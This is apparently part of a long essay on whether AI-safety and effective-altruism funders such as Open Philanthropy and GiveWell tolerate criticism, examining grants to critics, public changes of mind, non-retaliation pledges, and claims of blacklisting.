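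MIRI received another $2.65 million in February 2019, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019), and $7.7 million in February 2020. MIRI (2020) expected the two grants together to cover about 60 percent of its budgets for 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy set the size of the 2020 grant by combining committee members' judgments, which makes it harder for one offended person to block a grant.

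Yudkowsky published *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* nearly six years after the last of these four grants, so the grants can't show how Open Philanthropy would treat a grantee whose co-founder had already written such a post. If Open Philanthropy turned MIRI down now, we couldn't infer retaliation either, because it had put its doubts about MIRI's research in writing nine years before the post.

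The 2016 explanation also shows how much room there is for hidden retaliation. Open Philanthropy thought one could argue for any figure between nothing and $1.5 million a year. If an officer annoyed by criticism had chosen $300,000 instead of $500,000, nobody could have shown that the criticism was the cause, and even the officer might not have realized it.

Nuño Sempere's criticism fits the definition much better, because he criticized Open Philanthropy's grant decisions, openness and donors under his own name. In *A Critical Review of Open Philanthropy's Bet On Criminal Justice Reform* (2022), he argued that Open Philanthropy had spent about half of the $200 million after its own analysis suggested that other causes were better. He speculated that the progressive politics of Moskovitz and Tuna had influenced the choice of cause, and he suspected that Open Philanthropy hadn't published some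 critical details about its reasons.

Open Philanthropy's staff read the post before it came out. Ozzie Gooen, founder and director of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI), where Sempere then worked, wrote that they had also seen an earlier, less carefully worded version. To his surprise, the staff member who dealt with it recommended publishing for the sake of community discussion. After publication, staff thanked Sempere for sharing the draft and disputed several of his points. For instance, they said that an apparent jump in spending in 2019 came from recording multi-year grants in full in their first year. This behavior is consistent with tolerance of criticism, but an intolerant funder might have done the same, since trying to stop the post could have caused a bigger scandal than the post itself.

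What happened to Sempere's funding is much harder to learn from. EA Forum's *Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute* (QURI) records over $650,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $200,000 from the Future Fund as of June 2022, the month of the critique. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, also lists the Long-Term Future Fund as a main funder. Neither mentions Open Philanthropy, so it may have had no grant to cut. QURI's largest risk that year turned out to be the Future Fund, which collapsed in November for reasons unrelated to Sempere.

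Sempere went on to build Sentinel, which watches for emerging global catastrophes. In November 2025, rai and NunoSempere (2025) reported in *Sentinel* that they had about $700,000 toward a budget of $1.6 million, but did not name the donors. Criticizing the field's largest funder evidently didn't prevent him from getting funding. To tell whether Open Philanthropy itself held the critique against him, we would need to know whether he ever applied to it and what happened.

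The table includes two more cases. The Forecasting Research Institute had already won an award from Open Philanthropy for challenging its views on AI. It got much larger grants in February 2025, according to Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute* (2025). The dates and amounts for Lightcone come from Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, which also lists other organizations' grants.

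| Critic | Criticism | Target | Grants from Open Philanthropy | Why the case falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 2016 prediction that reviewers could miss real progress | Grant decisions | $3.75M in 2017 | The criticism was mild |
| Yudkowsky, of MIRI | December 2025 post | Beliefs about AI, grant decisions | Four to MIRI, August 2016 to February 2020 | The grants came first |
| Sempere, then at QURI | June 2022 review | Grant decisions, conduct, donors | Not among QURI's listed funders | No later grant to examine |
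| Forecasting Research Institute | Results of its 2022 tournament | Beliefs about AI | $10.1M in February 2025 | The criticism wasn't about the funder |
| Habryka, of Lightcone | November 2024 exchange with Muehlhauser | Conduct, donors | $4.5M in September 2022, $3M in October 2023 | The grants came first |

None of the five is a harsh critic whom Open Philanthropy later funded, though it or another funder may well have funded such people. A grants database doesn't record what applicants had written beforehand, so a funder that wants credit for these grants will probably have to identify them itself, with the critic's permission.

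### How much a funded critic would prove

If a funder did produce a case that met all four conditions, a skeptical grantee could still object that funding one critic is cheap. A $200,000 grant would be about 0.02 percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Even a funder that hated the critic might think it worth paying that much for an example to show journalists.

An intolerant funder would mind the unpleasantness of funding a known critic more than the money. But it can put up with that once, so one funded critic is much weaker evidence of tolerance than several.

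Ideally, a grantee would compare how often a funder supports critics with how often it supports similar applicants. Suppose 20 harsh critics apply and the funder supports one. If it normally funds a quarter of comparable proposals, it should have funded about five of the critics, and a tolerant funder would fund one or none only about 2 percent of the time. The single grant would then look like a token. But if the funder normally accepts one proposal in 20, a tolerant funder would make one grant on average. Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy declines the vast majority of the opportunities it comes across, so it might fund few critics without being biased against them. Outsiders can't do this calculation for any real funder without knowing how many critics applied.

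A grant can also make a critic quieter, because someone who was free to attack a funder last year may now depend on it for most of their budget. The funder then gets credit for tolerance while hearing less criticism. A grantee should therefore check whether the critic kept criticizing the funder after the grant and whether the funder then renewed the grant, since few intolerant funders would keep funding an active critic just to appear tolerant.

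Another objection is that funders choose mild critics. Sempere's post was hard on Open Philanthropy in places, but he also called it one of the best philanthropic organizations around and apologized in advance for seeming harsh. Open Philanthropy replied that it welcomed "constructive criticism". His case doesn't show how a funder would treat an applicant who has called it corrupt.

This objection is mostly right, but a grantee can allow for it by looking at the harshest critic the funder has supported rather than the number of critics. If a funder supported someone who accused it of hiding a conflict of interest, a grantee who wants to complain about slow decisions has little reason to worry.

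Tone makes the comparison harder. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reservations about MIRI included its habit of communicating in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways", which Open Philanthropy thought had put mainstream researchers off the subject. That is a legitimate concern about an organization that needs to persuade people. But a funder could use nearly the same words about a grantee that had been undiplomatic toward the funder itself, and might sincerely believe it was raising the same concern.

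A funder may also want to punish a critic but fund them anyway because nobody else can do the work. Suppose it scores projects from 0 to 100, funds those above 60, and deducts points for criticism. If it funds a critic whose project scored 95 before the deduction, the penalty could be anything less than 35 points. This should not reassure a grantee whose project would score 70, since a 20-point penalty would put the project below the cutoff. If the funder supports a critic whose project scored 62, the penalty must be less than 2 points.

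The best evidence that a funder tolerates criticism comes from grants to critics who only just deserved them, but the critics a funder is most likely to boast about are probably its strongest grantees. Outsiders rarely know how close a decision was. MIRI's first grant is an exception, because Open Philanthropy wrote that it could have justified giving nothing. If MIRI had publicly accused Open Philanthropy of something serious beforehand, the grant would have been excellent evidence of tolerance.

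The objection about people who stay silent is the hardest to answer. Gooen thanked Open Philanthropy for encouraging Sempere to publish, but in the same comment he wrote that he found the organization a very intimidating target, mainly because so many people hope for money from it or from funders who listen to it. He thought publicly criticizing it looked risky relative to the benefits, even though such organizations often appreciate feedback.

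If people like this stay silent, the critics who speak will tend to be those with other sources of money, such as QURI. A good record with such critics doesn't show how the funder would treat a group that relies on the funder for 80 percent of its budget, because retaliating against an independent critic achieves little and is likely to become public.

A funder can make its invitations to criticism more credible by supporting critics who depend on it heavily. Renewing one grant to a small organization that had attacked the funder and had no other source of funding would add as much credibility as several grants to critics with three other donors.

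### Reserving a share for critical work

One idea raised in the dispute over "Democratising Risk" was to set aside a fixed percentage of research funding for work critical of the funder. One percent of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 would be about $10 million, enough to give 12 groups $800,000 each.

As a signal, reserving a share of funding for critics has an advantage over giving them occasional grants. The funder commits before it knows who will apply, so it can't wait for a convenient critic and then take credit for funding them. A funder intolerant of criticism would also dislike having to find new critics to fund every year.

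Most of this advantage disappears if the funder decides what counts as critical. By Muehlhauser's count, Open Philanthropy had already funded hundreds of people who disagreed with its basic premises, so it could have announced a large reserve for critical work and filled it without changing any of its grants. Grants to MIRI, which is pessimistic about AI, would have counted, and so would grants to the Forecasting Research Institute, whose forecasters were much more optimistic.

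An outside panel could decide which critics to fund, but if the funder appoints the panel's members and can replace them, they too have a reason to be careful about offending it. Giving the panel a fixed sum for several years would help. The funder would then be paying for criticism it had no say over, some of it surely bad, and would have to explain that to its donors.

A simpler rule would make eligible any applicant who had publicly criticized the funder's grants or conduct before the reserve was announced, whatever they now wanted to study. People could check this from dated posts, and nobody could qualify by writing a quick attack after the announcement. But the rule works only once, because a later cutoff would give people an incentive to publish complaints to become eligible.

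The reserve might make some critics worse off. Suppose critics submit $15 million worth of proposals that merit funding. If officers send them all to the $10 million reserve, $5 million worth of good work goes unfunded because critics proposed it. In a year with only $4 million worth of good proposals from critics, the funder would have to spend $6 million on proposals that don't merit funding or break its promise. A reserve therefore gives even a tolerant funder a reason to treat critics differently from other applicants.

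Sempere suggested two other ways to pay for criticism, both of which mostly avoid the argument over what counts as critical. He thought that someone who realized in 2017 that the criminal justice grants were a mistake might have struggled to tell Open Philanthropy in a way it found useful, and would have had little incentive to try. When a funder puts a lot of money into a new cause, it could offer a prize for the best criticism of that decision and a larger bounty for criticism that changes its plans. Because the decision is fixed in advance, people can't win by disagreeing about something harmless. On a $200 million program, a prize fund of $200,000 would add 0.1 percent to the cost.

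He also suggested that Open Philanthropy choose a measure of success for a grant, state the probability that the grant would meet it, and let advisers bet against that estimate. Advisers who were good at predicting which grants it would regret would gradually win its money, even if no grant officer liked their arguments, and could spend it however they chose.

Sempere saw several problems with this, including the law on prediction markets and the risk that advisers would want Open Philanthropy to fail. He also said success could be judged by something as loose as a named employee's later opinion of the grant, which would give the funder some control over who wins. He proposed offering the bets to trusted advisers, which would probably leave out the critics a funder finds hardest to tolerate.

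## Public changes of mind credited to critics

The AI Worldviews Contest paid critics but hardly changed the judges' views. A grantee who wants to know whether criticism ever influences funders needs to see a funder change its position and say whose criticism persuaded it.

A credited update includes the funder's old view, its new view or decision, and the name of the critic who prompted the change. If the funder leaves out the old view, readers can't tell how much it conceded. If it leaves out the new view or decision, it has thanked the critic without reporting a change. If it doesn't name a critic, it may have changed its mind for other reasons.

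A funder that is intolerant of criticism should find it harder than a tolerant one to publicly credit a critic for a change of mind. Doing so shows donors that the funder got something wrong, makes people listen more closely to the critic's next complaint, and shows everyone else that criticizing this funder can work. A tolerant funder that wants more criticism will see that last effect as a benefit.

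An intolerant funder also has an easy alternative, which is to make the same change and say nothing about the critic.

### GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute

The best-documented case comes from GiveWell, which works on global health rather than AI safety. GiveWell has directed millions of dollars to programs that treat children for intestinal worms, mainly because a trial in Kenya found that treated children earned more as adults. GiveWell's model assumed that this gain lasted 40 years without fading.

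In July 2022 three researchers at the Happier Lives Institute, a group that studies wellbeing, pointed out that the economic gain in the deworming trial's data shrank by about 12 percent a year. Allowing for this decline cut the total economic benefit by 60 percent. According to the institute's *Four prize-winning posts from 2022* (2022), nearly all the deworming charities GiveWell recommended would then have fallen below its funding bar of ten times the value of giving poor people the money.

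Alex Cohen, a senior researcher at GiveWell, replied on the forum where the critique appeared. He agreed that GiveWell hadn't given the issue enough weight and guessed that fixing it would lower the estimated cost-effectiveness of deworming by 10 to 30 percent. If GiveWell had done so in 2019, it would have recommended $2 million to $8 million less for deworming, out of $55 million.

Cohen gave three reasons for expecting a smaller cut than 60 percent:

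- **The starting point.** The critics began with the average effect across three follow-up surveys and made it decline from there. But if the effect really was declining, the early years must have been above the average.
- **Noise.** The surveys gave imprecise estimates, so the apparent decline could be chance.
- **The existing discount.** GiveWell already cut the Kenyan result by 87 percent because it seemed too large to be true, and a smaller result would need a smaller discount. In Cohen's illustration, a skeptic who expects an effect of about 0.5 and sees a result of 10 ends up believing 1.1. If the result is 5, the skeptic believes 0.8. Halving the evidence lowers the estimate by only about a quarter.

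The institute had objected to the last of these in advance, puzzled that someone who corrects one part of an analysis could then adjust another to keep the answer plausible. A suspicious grantee might see this as a way of conceding a point without accepting its consequences, though Cohen said GiveWell had always made the two adjustments together.

GiveWell gave the institute $20,000 for its unsolicited critique, partly because it had helped inspire GiveWell's Change Our Mind Contest. The critique also won an honorable mention in the Criticism and Red Teaming Contest, which GiveWell didn't run. The two first-prize winners in the Change Our Mind Contest each received $20,000 as well. That contest drew 49 entries, in which a GiveWell researcher found 100 separate suggestions. GiveWell thought they might shift money between programs but probably wouldn't change which charities it recommended.

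GiveWell published the promised revision in 2023. In *GiveWell's updated estimate of deworming and decay*, Cohen described the old assumption and the new one, and thanked the Happier Lives Institute at the top of the document for its criticism.

The final cut was 10 percent. GiveWell had assumed that deworming raised income by a constant 1.4 percent or so, and valued the total benefits at 0.115 on its scale. If the effect fades, the gain is about 1.6 percent after ten years, 1.5 percent after fifteen and 1.3 percent after twenty, and keeps falling. The total is then worth 0.093. Cohen weighted the two assumptions equally, which gave 0.104. Even with full weight on fading, the cut would have been only about 19 percent.

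The cut shrank from the critics' 60 percent to the bottom of GiveWell's own range. A funder that wanted to look humble while conceding as little as possible would have done much the same. But in February 2023 one of the critics added a note to the original post, accepting that GiveWell's higher starting value was reasonable and that it made the cut much smaller. The institute had already won its $20,000 by then, but anyone can check the point about the starting value.

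The payment doesn't seem to have stopped the institute from voicing disagreement. One of its researchers welcomed Cohen's document but thought that more work on comparable studies would give a different result. GiveWell had counted three such studies in which effects grew over time, three in which they shrank and four with mixed results. It later reclassified one of the studies with growing effects as mixed and noted the correction at the top of the page.

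The change had little effect on grants. GiveWell told readers that it wouldn't affect the funding decision in most places. Its example of an exception was a program in Lagos, Nigeria, which fell from 9.9 times as good as cash to 8.9, against a bar of 10. (Strictly, the program had already missed the bar.)

A much bigger change came in August 2022, a month after the critique, when GiveWell took four deworming programs off its list of top charities. The institute's critique does not seem to have caused this change. Green (2022), in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, reports that GiveWell had adopted new criteria and found deworming too uncertain to meet them. One of the charities said it had been given ample notice. If GiveWell was already planning to demote deworming, admitting a flaw in the deworming model may have been slightly easier.

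GiveWell was also careful about whom it credited. Several contest entrants noticed a problem in its malaria calculations. GiveWell replied that it had already known of a problem there and drafted a fix months earlier, and that it didn't think any entrant had identified the exact fault. A funder that only wanted to look responsive could have credited them anyway, so GiveWell's reply makes its thanks to the Happier Lives Institute more believable.

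The case is good evidence that GiveWell tolerated technical criticism of its models. However, nobody had accused it of anything worse than a questionable assumption, and correcting a spreadsheet is less embarrassing for a funder than almost any other correction.

### Changes of mind at Open Philanthropy

Holden Karnofsky's change of mind had the largest consequences for AI safety. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* that he had become more positive about work on the risks of advanced AI, about the effective altruism community, and about projects that can't learn from quick feedback. He had gone from a skeptic of funding AI safety to an advocate, which was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to fund it.

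Holden Karnofsky described his earlier view in detail. In 2012 he had published a long case against supporting MIRI. Few people with relevant expertise shared MIRI's worries, and he assumed the experts had good reasons they weren't bothering to explain. He later decided that there was no field of experts on the question.

The post doesn't name anyone who persuaded him, but his longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, gives others more credit. It identifies Yudkowsky and MIRI as the source of the ideas he had doubted and praises the reasoning of Carl Shulman, one of the people who had argued for them. It also says that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than MIRI's staff or the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

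But Karnofsky attributed the change mostly to new observations. The most dramatic was the reception of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Karnofsky had skimmed it before publication, found its message much like MIRI's, and expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it got a lot of favorable attention, and the objections he saw didn't convince him. He also considered whether he easily could have, and should have, changed his mind sooner, and wrote that it didn't feel that way to him.

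The third part is therefore only half present. Karnofsky named people who had been right before he was, but didn't say that their arguments had changed his mind. His account may well be accurate, but it isn't very encouraging to critics, who might conclude that Open Philanthropy would listen only after everyone else had. He did conclude that in future he would be less likely to treat a lack of expert support as evidence that an argument was wrong, which should help critics without impressive credentials.

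Alexander Berger publicly admitted a mistake over Wytham Abbey but did not credit any critic. Open Philanthropy had paid for most of the purchase of the abbey, a historic building in Oxford, as an events venue. The purchase drew criticism in the press, on social media and on the Effective Altruism Forum. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Berger (2024) wrote that he had personally made a mistake in not objecting to the grant when he was co-chief executive. He had thought it posed no major risk to Open Philanthropy, but had missed how something people could parody as an "effective altruist castle" would harm the reputations of many who had nothing to do with it. He now wanted a higher bar for grants that might look profligate.

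Berger conceded less than many critics had alleged. He explained that the grant had fallen below Open Philanthropy's bar because the bar rose after FTX collapsed, and he didn't think that alone was a big problem. He didn't say that the venue had been a waste of money by the standards of the time.

Max Daniel, who evaluated the venue for Open Philanthropy, found that its past events hadn't justified its running costs under the new bar. He ranked public relations among his ten most important considerations in the decision to stop funding it, but not among the top three. Critics had therefore won an admission about how the purchase looked, but had no part in the calculation that led to the sale. The sale closed in November 2025 for £6 million, less than the original price.

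One forum commenter suggested that the admission took so long because Open Philanthropy couldn't publicly regret the grant without undermining a grantee it was still supporting. That would be a respectable reason, and a tolerant funder may often be in this position.

Berger conceded less in Coefficient's 2026 letter, where he credited other people with better forecasts of AI progress. Some of them were probably his own staff, since the 2024 review said rapid progress had surprised some of his colleagues less than it surprised him.

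| Change of mind | Earlier view stated? | New view or decision stated? | Critic named? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell on deworming, 2023 | Yes | Yes, a 10 percent cut | Yes |
| Karnofsky on AI risk, 2016 | Yes, at length | Yes, Open Philanthropy began funding the field | Partly, as people who had been right |
| Berger on Wytham Abbey, 2024 | Yes | Yes, a higher bar for grants that look profligate | No |
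| Berger on AI progress, 2026 | Yes | Yes, others had forecast it better | A group, for its forecasts |

Only GiveWell's example has all three parts in full, and GiveWell isn't an AI safety funder. Karnofsky's and Berger's statements show a grantee trying to judge Coefficient that its leaders will admit to having been wrong, but they are weaker evidence about what happens to the person who pointed out the mistake.

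In the comments where Open Philanthropy shared the review, one reader thanked Berger for acknowledging a mistake, which the reader called difficult and uncommon in leaders. Another commenter complained that Open Philanthropy had promised a grant to an AI safety project, then cut it by exactly the amount another funder offered. The story turned out to be partly wrong, and the commenter apologized and said Open Philanthropy had broken no promises. But even after seeing Berger, the chief executive, admit a mistake, the commenter had withheld the project's name, partly to protect its chances of getting money from Open Philanthropy.

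### An experiment on sharing criticism

Research suggests that managers may reassure people more by sharing criticism they have received than by asking for new criticism. In *Taking Your Team Behind the Curtain*, Coutifaris and Grant (2022) studied psychological safety, the belief that people on a team can raise concerns without being punished.

The research began with chief executives who already asked for feedback, talked openly about feedback they had received, or did both. Board members rated how safe each company's top management team was, and each behavior was associated with higher ratings.

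Coutifaris and Grant then ran a field experiment, randomly assigning some leaders to ask for feedback about their performance and others to share criticisms and suggestions they had already received. A year later, only sharing had made teams feel safer. Two years on, they interviewed leaders and employees to find out why. According to Beasley's summary in *Should you be forthcoming about your shortcomings?*, asking worked at first, but most leaders then got defensive or ignored what they heard. Leaders who shared criticism had in effect publicly promised to keep doing so, and their employees began to talk about their own shortcomings too.

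In Big Think's *Share Your Flaws to Spike Psychological Safety*, Grant says that when you ask for criticism, people "don't know whether you really mean it." Grantees have the same problem with grantmakers' invitations to criticize them.

The experiment doesn't show that sharing criticism is a reliable signal of tolerance. Because the assignment was random, leaders who hated criticism were as likely to be told to share it as leaders who welcomed it, so the instruction couldn't distinguish between them. Teams still felt safer, perhaps because sharing made the leaders more tolerant, as the interviews suggest, or because some employees trusted leaders they shouldn't have. An intolerant funder that published its critics' complaints might also reassure grantees until one of them tested its tolerance.

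Leaders in the experiment also had an easier task than a funder that publicly credits a critic with changing its mind. They had to talk about criticism but didn't have to agree with it, change a decision or credit the critic publicly.

Coutifaris and Grant found that leaders who shared criticism of themselves didn't damage their reputations for competence. This is encouraging for tolerant funders that worry about looking foolish, but it also makes a public change of mind weaker evidence of tolerance. If admitting a mistake does little harm to a funder's standing with its donors, an intolerant funder can do it too. An intolerant funder would still dislike making the critic more influential and attracting more critics, so a grantee should give most weight to changes of mind that do both.

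### How funders can choose what to concede

A funder has a lot of control over which critics it credits. By 2016 Karnofsky regarded effective altruists as the closest thing Open Philanthropy had to a natural peer group, and he shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from the Future of Humanity Institute. He considered whether his changing social circle had influenced him and judged it a minor factor. Even if it was, praising people he had come to like and was starting to fund would have been easier than praising an enemy. When a funder credits a critic, a grantee should consider how well the two were getting on beforehand.

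A funder can also concede only small errors. It might correct ten spreadsheets a year, thank ten people by name, and never admit to a bad grant. The dollar size of a correction is an imperfect guide to how hard it was to admit, because a small mistake can be humiliating and an expensive one can be nobody's fault. The Wytham Abbey statement credited nobody, but it was probably more embarrassing for Berger than the deworming update was for anyone at GiveWell. In the most convincing update, a senior person would admit to a bad decision and name the critic who had said it was bad.

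A change is harder to interpret when a funder does what its critics wanted without mentioning them. Some might say Good Ventures did this in October 2025, when it partially returned to areas it had left. The funder may be denying its critics credit, or it may have had other reasons. Sometimes there are too many critics to name, or the one who mattered asked to stay anonymous. Grantees who see only the new policy can't tell which explanation is right. A critic who suspects that a funder used their argument could ask it to say so in public, which would be easy for a tolerant funder to do.

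A tolerant funder may also credit nobody because the criticism it gets is bad. Suppose ten critics write to each funder in a year, and a tolerant funder credits every critic who is right about something new while an intolerant one credits nobody. If each critic has a 5 percent chance of being right about something new, the tolerant funder will credit nobody in about 60 percent of years. A grantee who starts out 60 percent confident that a funder is tolerant should drop only to 47 percent after a year in which it credits nobody. If each critic has a 20 percent chance, the tolerant funder will credit nobody in 11 percent of years, and the grantee's confidence should drop to 14 percent after such a year.

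Outsiders rarely know which of these describes a real funder, since they don't see the criticism it receives privately. Fear makes this even harder to judge, because a funder can't credit criticism that grantees are too afraid to share.

A funder can publish the criticism it rejected and explain its reasons. GiveWell did this with its contest winners. It gave one entry a first prize of $20,000 for suggesting several changes to its analysis of water treatment, then listed the ones it expected to reject, including a request to add a study whose results it found implausible. Readers could compare the critics' argument with GiveWell's answer and judge whether the rejection was fair.

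## Pledges not to retaliate

A funder could promise in writing not to treat grantees worse for criticizing it. Like an informal assurance, such a pledge is worth little unless somebody is likely to notice when the funder breaks it. A retaliatory rejection is hard to spot because most rejections have nothing to do with criticism.

No AI safety funder seems to have published a formal pledge not to retaliate against critics. The closest thing is Karnofsky's assurance about beliefs, made in a forum comment. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2026) answers applicants' questions on topics such as fiscal sponsors and reapplying, but doesn't mention what happens to people who criticize it.

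A formal pledge would have to name the people it binds, which can be hard. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, planned to have 12 recommenders rank applications in the main round of its 2026 grants, and the recommenders change from year to year. An applicant is guaranteed their review only after getting a small, fast "speculation grant" from one of a separate group of people, some of them anonymous. A sister company, Survival and Flourishing Corp, can still refuse to pass on the money the recommenders award. A promise from the fund's managers would not stop any recommender from marking down a critic.

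The pledge would also have to cover what the funder tells other funders. The same fund reserves the right to share applications with them. This often helps applicants, but the fund could also pass on an unfriendly remark about a critic, who might then lose money from a funder they had never criticized.

### Retaliation and ordinary refusal

A funder that declines to renew a critic's grant isn't retaliating if its reason is that the work is weak or no longer fits its goals, even if the timing looks bad. Suppose a small group that keeps a database of AI accidents accuses its funder of favoring friends, and the funder then declines to renew the group's grant. The funder may have done so because the database was a year out of date, or because it had decided to spend its money on biosecurity instead.

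The funder may also think less of the group because the accusation was poor. Suppose the group counted several grants twice. Since its job is to count things accurately, the mistake is evidence about its work, and a funder that tolerates criticism can still take it into account. To check whether this is the funder's real reason, we can imagine that the group had made the same mistake in a post about another foundation. If the funder would not have thought less of the group in that case, it is punishing the group for criticizing the funder.

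A funder can reject a group for both legitimate and retaliatory reasons. Suppose a funder renews grants that score at least 60 out of 100, and a group that would have scored 64 publishes a post criticizing the funder that contains a counting mistake and an insult. An officer takes off 2 points for the mistake and 3 for the insult, leaving 59. Without the deduction for the insult, the group would have kept its grant, so this is retaliation. But the officer could truthfully tell the group that its carelessness had counted against it, and might not realize that the insult had changed the outcome.

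The exception for poor criticism is also the easiest to abuse, because people tend to find arguments against themselves weak. A pledge that protected only "constructive" or "good-faith" criticism would let the funder read the criticism before deciding whether the pledge applied. A safer pledge would protect all criticism and let the funder mark critics down only for specific factual errors that it is willing to list.

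### How many refusals it takes to notice

Suppose a funder refuses renewal to 20 percent of its ordinary grantees and 30 percent of its critics, although both groups do equally good work. A researcher with the funder's complete records could compare the two rates, but some gap would often appear by luck even if the funder treated both groups alike. Researchers usually accept a gap as real only if luck would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time.

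To have an 80 percent chance of meeting that standard, the researcher needs roughly this many people in each group:

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*))]² ÷ (*b* − *a*)²

Here *a* and *b* are the two refusal rates and *m* is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent standard and the 0.84 from the 80 percent chance of success. With rates of 20 and 30 percent, *n* is about 290. By the time the funder had dealt with 290 critics, it would have retaliated against about 29 of them.

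| Ordinary applicants refused | Critics refused | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 60% | about 23 |
| 90% | 95% | about 435 |

The last row is closer to a new applicant's situation, since funders reject most proposals. The funder in this row has halved critics' chances, from 10 percent to 5, but the researcher would need even more cases to detect the difference.

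No AI safety funder is likely to have 290 known critics among its grantees. Suppose it has 20, and its ordinary refusal rate is known to be exactly 20 percent. On average, four critics would be refused renewal without retaliation and six with it. At least eight would have to be refused for the result to meet the 5 percent standard, and the chance of that is only about 23 percent even with retaliation.

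Outsiders can't make even this comparison, because funders publish the grants they make but not the applications they reject. A lower approval rate for critics wouldn't prove retaliation, either. Some people become critics because a funder rejected them, so the researcher would have to leave out anyone whose criticism came after the decision. Critics may also propose riskier projects than other applicants.

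During the "Democratising Risk" dispute, a commenter defended Open Philanthropy by arguing that there is no retaliation because nobody has documented any. The strength of that argument depends on how likely retaliation is to come to light. If an intolerant funder retaliates against five critics a year for five years, and each case has a 1 in 100 chance of coming to light with good evidence, there is a 78 percent chance that none of the 25 will. A grantee who was 60 percent confident that the funder was tolerant should therefore be only 66 percent confident after five years without a documented case. If one case in five came to light, the grantee should be more than 99 percent confident after the same five years.

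Nobody knows which figure is more accurate, but a grantmaker that openly cut off its critics would surely be detected more often than one that scored their renewal applications slightly lower.

### Claims of blacklisting

A refusal is also weak evidence that a funder keeps a blacklist. At the funder that refuses 30 percent of critics instead of 20, someone who blames a refusal on their criticism is right one time in three. A tolerant funder still refuses 20 in every 100 critics, and any of them who blame their criticism are wrong. Suppose a critic is 60 percent confident that a funder is tolerant, and an intolerant one would behave as in this example. Losing a renewal should lower the critic's confidence to 50 percent.

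*Why People Use Burner Accounts* alleges that some effective altruist groups keep blacklists, and that this is more common in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its anonymous writer, who worked for an organization with significant funding from Open Philanthropy, had heard of people supposedly blacklisted for being "epistemically weak" or not "truth-seeking" enough. A friend who applied for an Open Philanthropy undergraduate scholarship was also told they were not "truth-seeking" enough. When the writer asked people what they meant by such terms, about half couldn't give a clear answer. The writer came to think that people often used the terms to hide that they simply didn't like someone.

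The writer doesn't say the friend had criticized anybody, so the friend's rejection isn't evidence of retaliation. A grantmaker might use the phrase about an applicant who argued badly in an interview. But the phrase is vague enough to cover almost any reason for rejection, including a bad one, so it does little to reassure a rejected critic.

The post also made an accusation that other people could check. The writer claimed that Open Philanthropy had bailed out a 2022 conference, the Future Forum, after it went into debt. The lead organizer replied that the event had never been in debt, and gave the dates when funders had approved its three grants, all before it opened. Another person who had helped run it confirmed this, and the writer retracted the claim.

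The writer deserves credit for the retraction, which shows that confident secondhand reports in this community can be wrong. It doesn't refute the stories about blacklists, but those claims survived partly because they contained nothing anyone could check. The writer also removed one anecdote about a blacklist at someone's request, so readers can't judge it.

The writer did not know whether Open Philanthropy kept a blacklist, and put the chance at between 1 and 20 percent. If being on it would cost an organization $400,000, as in the earlier example, the expected cost of a critical question would be between $4,000 and $80,000. A cautious employee might reasonably ask the question if the expected cost were $4,000 but not if it were $80,000.

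Outsiders can also guess wrong about why a funder refused a particular grant. One forum user wrote that it would be "political suicide" for Open Philanthropy to fund AI Safety Camp, a research training program, because of one organizer's public stances. The head of the Open Philanthropy team that had evaluated the camp replied that the camp leaders' involvement in protests had played no part in the refusal, which came before the post the user had linked to. The user thanked her and agreed to correct the text. We have only the funder's word about its motives, but people can check the order of events.

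In a public discussion in 2024, Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure, writing under his real name, told Moskovitz that Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas looked to him like a blacklist of methods, associations and conclusions. Lightcone was one of the groups affected. Moskovitz accepted that he had used broad strokes, because he couldn't get to know every grantee. Habryka also wrote in the discussion that the combined grants of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were quite bad for the world.

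Two years later, the Survival and Flourishing Fund listed a grant to Lightcone from Moskovitz, apparently of $3,011,000, his largest in the round. The grant is some of the better evidence that a donor in this field can tolerate harsh criticism, because the critic had publicly attacked the donor's grants by name before the money came. Moskovitz probably didn't pick Lightcone himself. As Habryka explained to Chen, the fund's recommenders rank the organizations, and donors then decide how much money to put behind each recommender. But the donors act last and can see which grants their money would make, so Moskovitz or his advisers could have withheld the money. Since it went through another fund, the grant isn't evidence about Coefficient's own officers.

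Funders outside AI safety have dropped grantees over things they said. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How a Single Instagram Post Cost One Nonprofit a Quarter of Its Budget*, nonprofit leader Shauf-Bajar describes a video call in which executives of the Wellspring Philanthropic Fund ended years of support for her group, which lost $250,000. By her account, they cited a 15-month-old post calling on Asian Americans to speak out against Israel's oppression of Palestinians. The Chronicle's *Nonprofits Are Taking a Stance on Gaza and Paying the Price* (2024) describes other foundations threatening to pull support, and cautious ones asking grantees to remove words such as "ceasefire" from their websites.

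None of these grantees had criticized their funders, so they didn't suffer retaliation in the sense used here. But their cases make it harder to believe that foundations wouldn't end a grant over a public statement. Wellspring's decision became news partly because, if Shauf-Bajar is right, the executives gave their real reason. A funder that had watched Wellspring's experience would probably give a vaguer one. Nonprofit leaders estimate that progressive groups have quietly lost millions of dollars in similar ways.

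### Rules against particular kinds of speech

A funder can also announce in advance what it won't tolerate. In the 2026 conversation with Chen, Habryka described a recent policy like this at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. By his account, anyone who did anything that remotely looked like advocating violence, or told a joke in which a fictional character did, would be "banned forever" from the fund's money. He thought people used such rules to pursue political grudges, and that the rules frightened others into silence.

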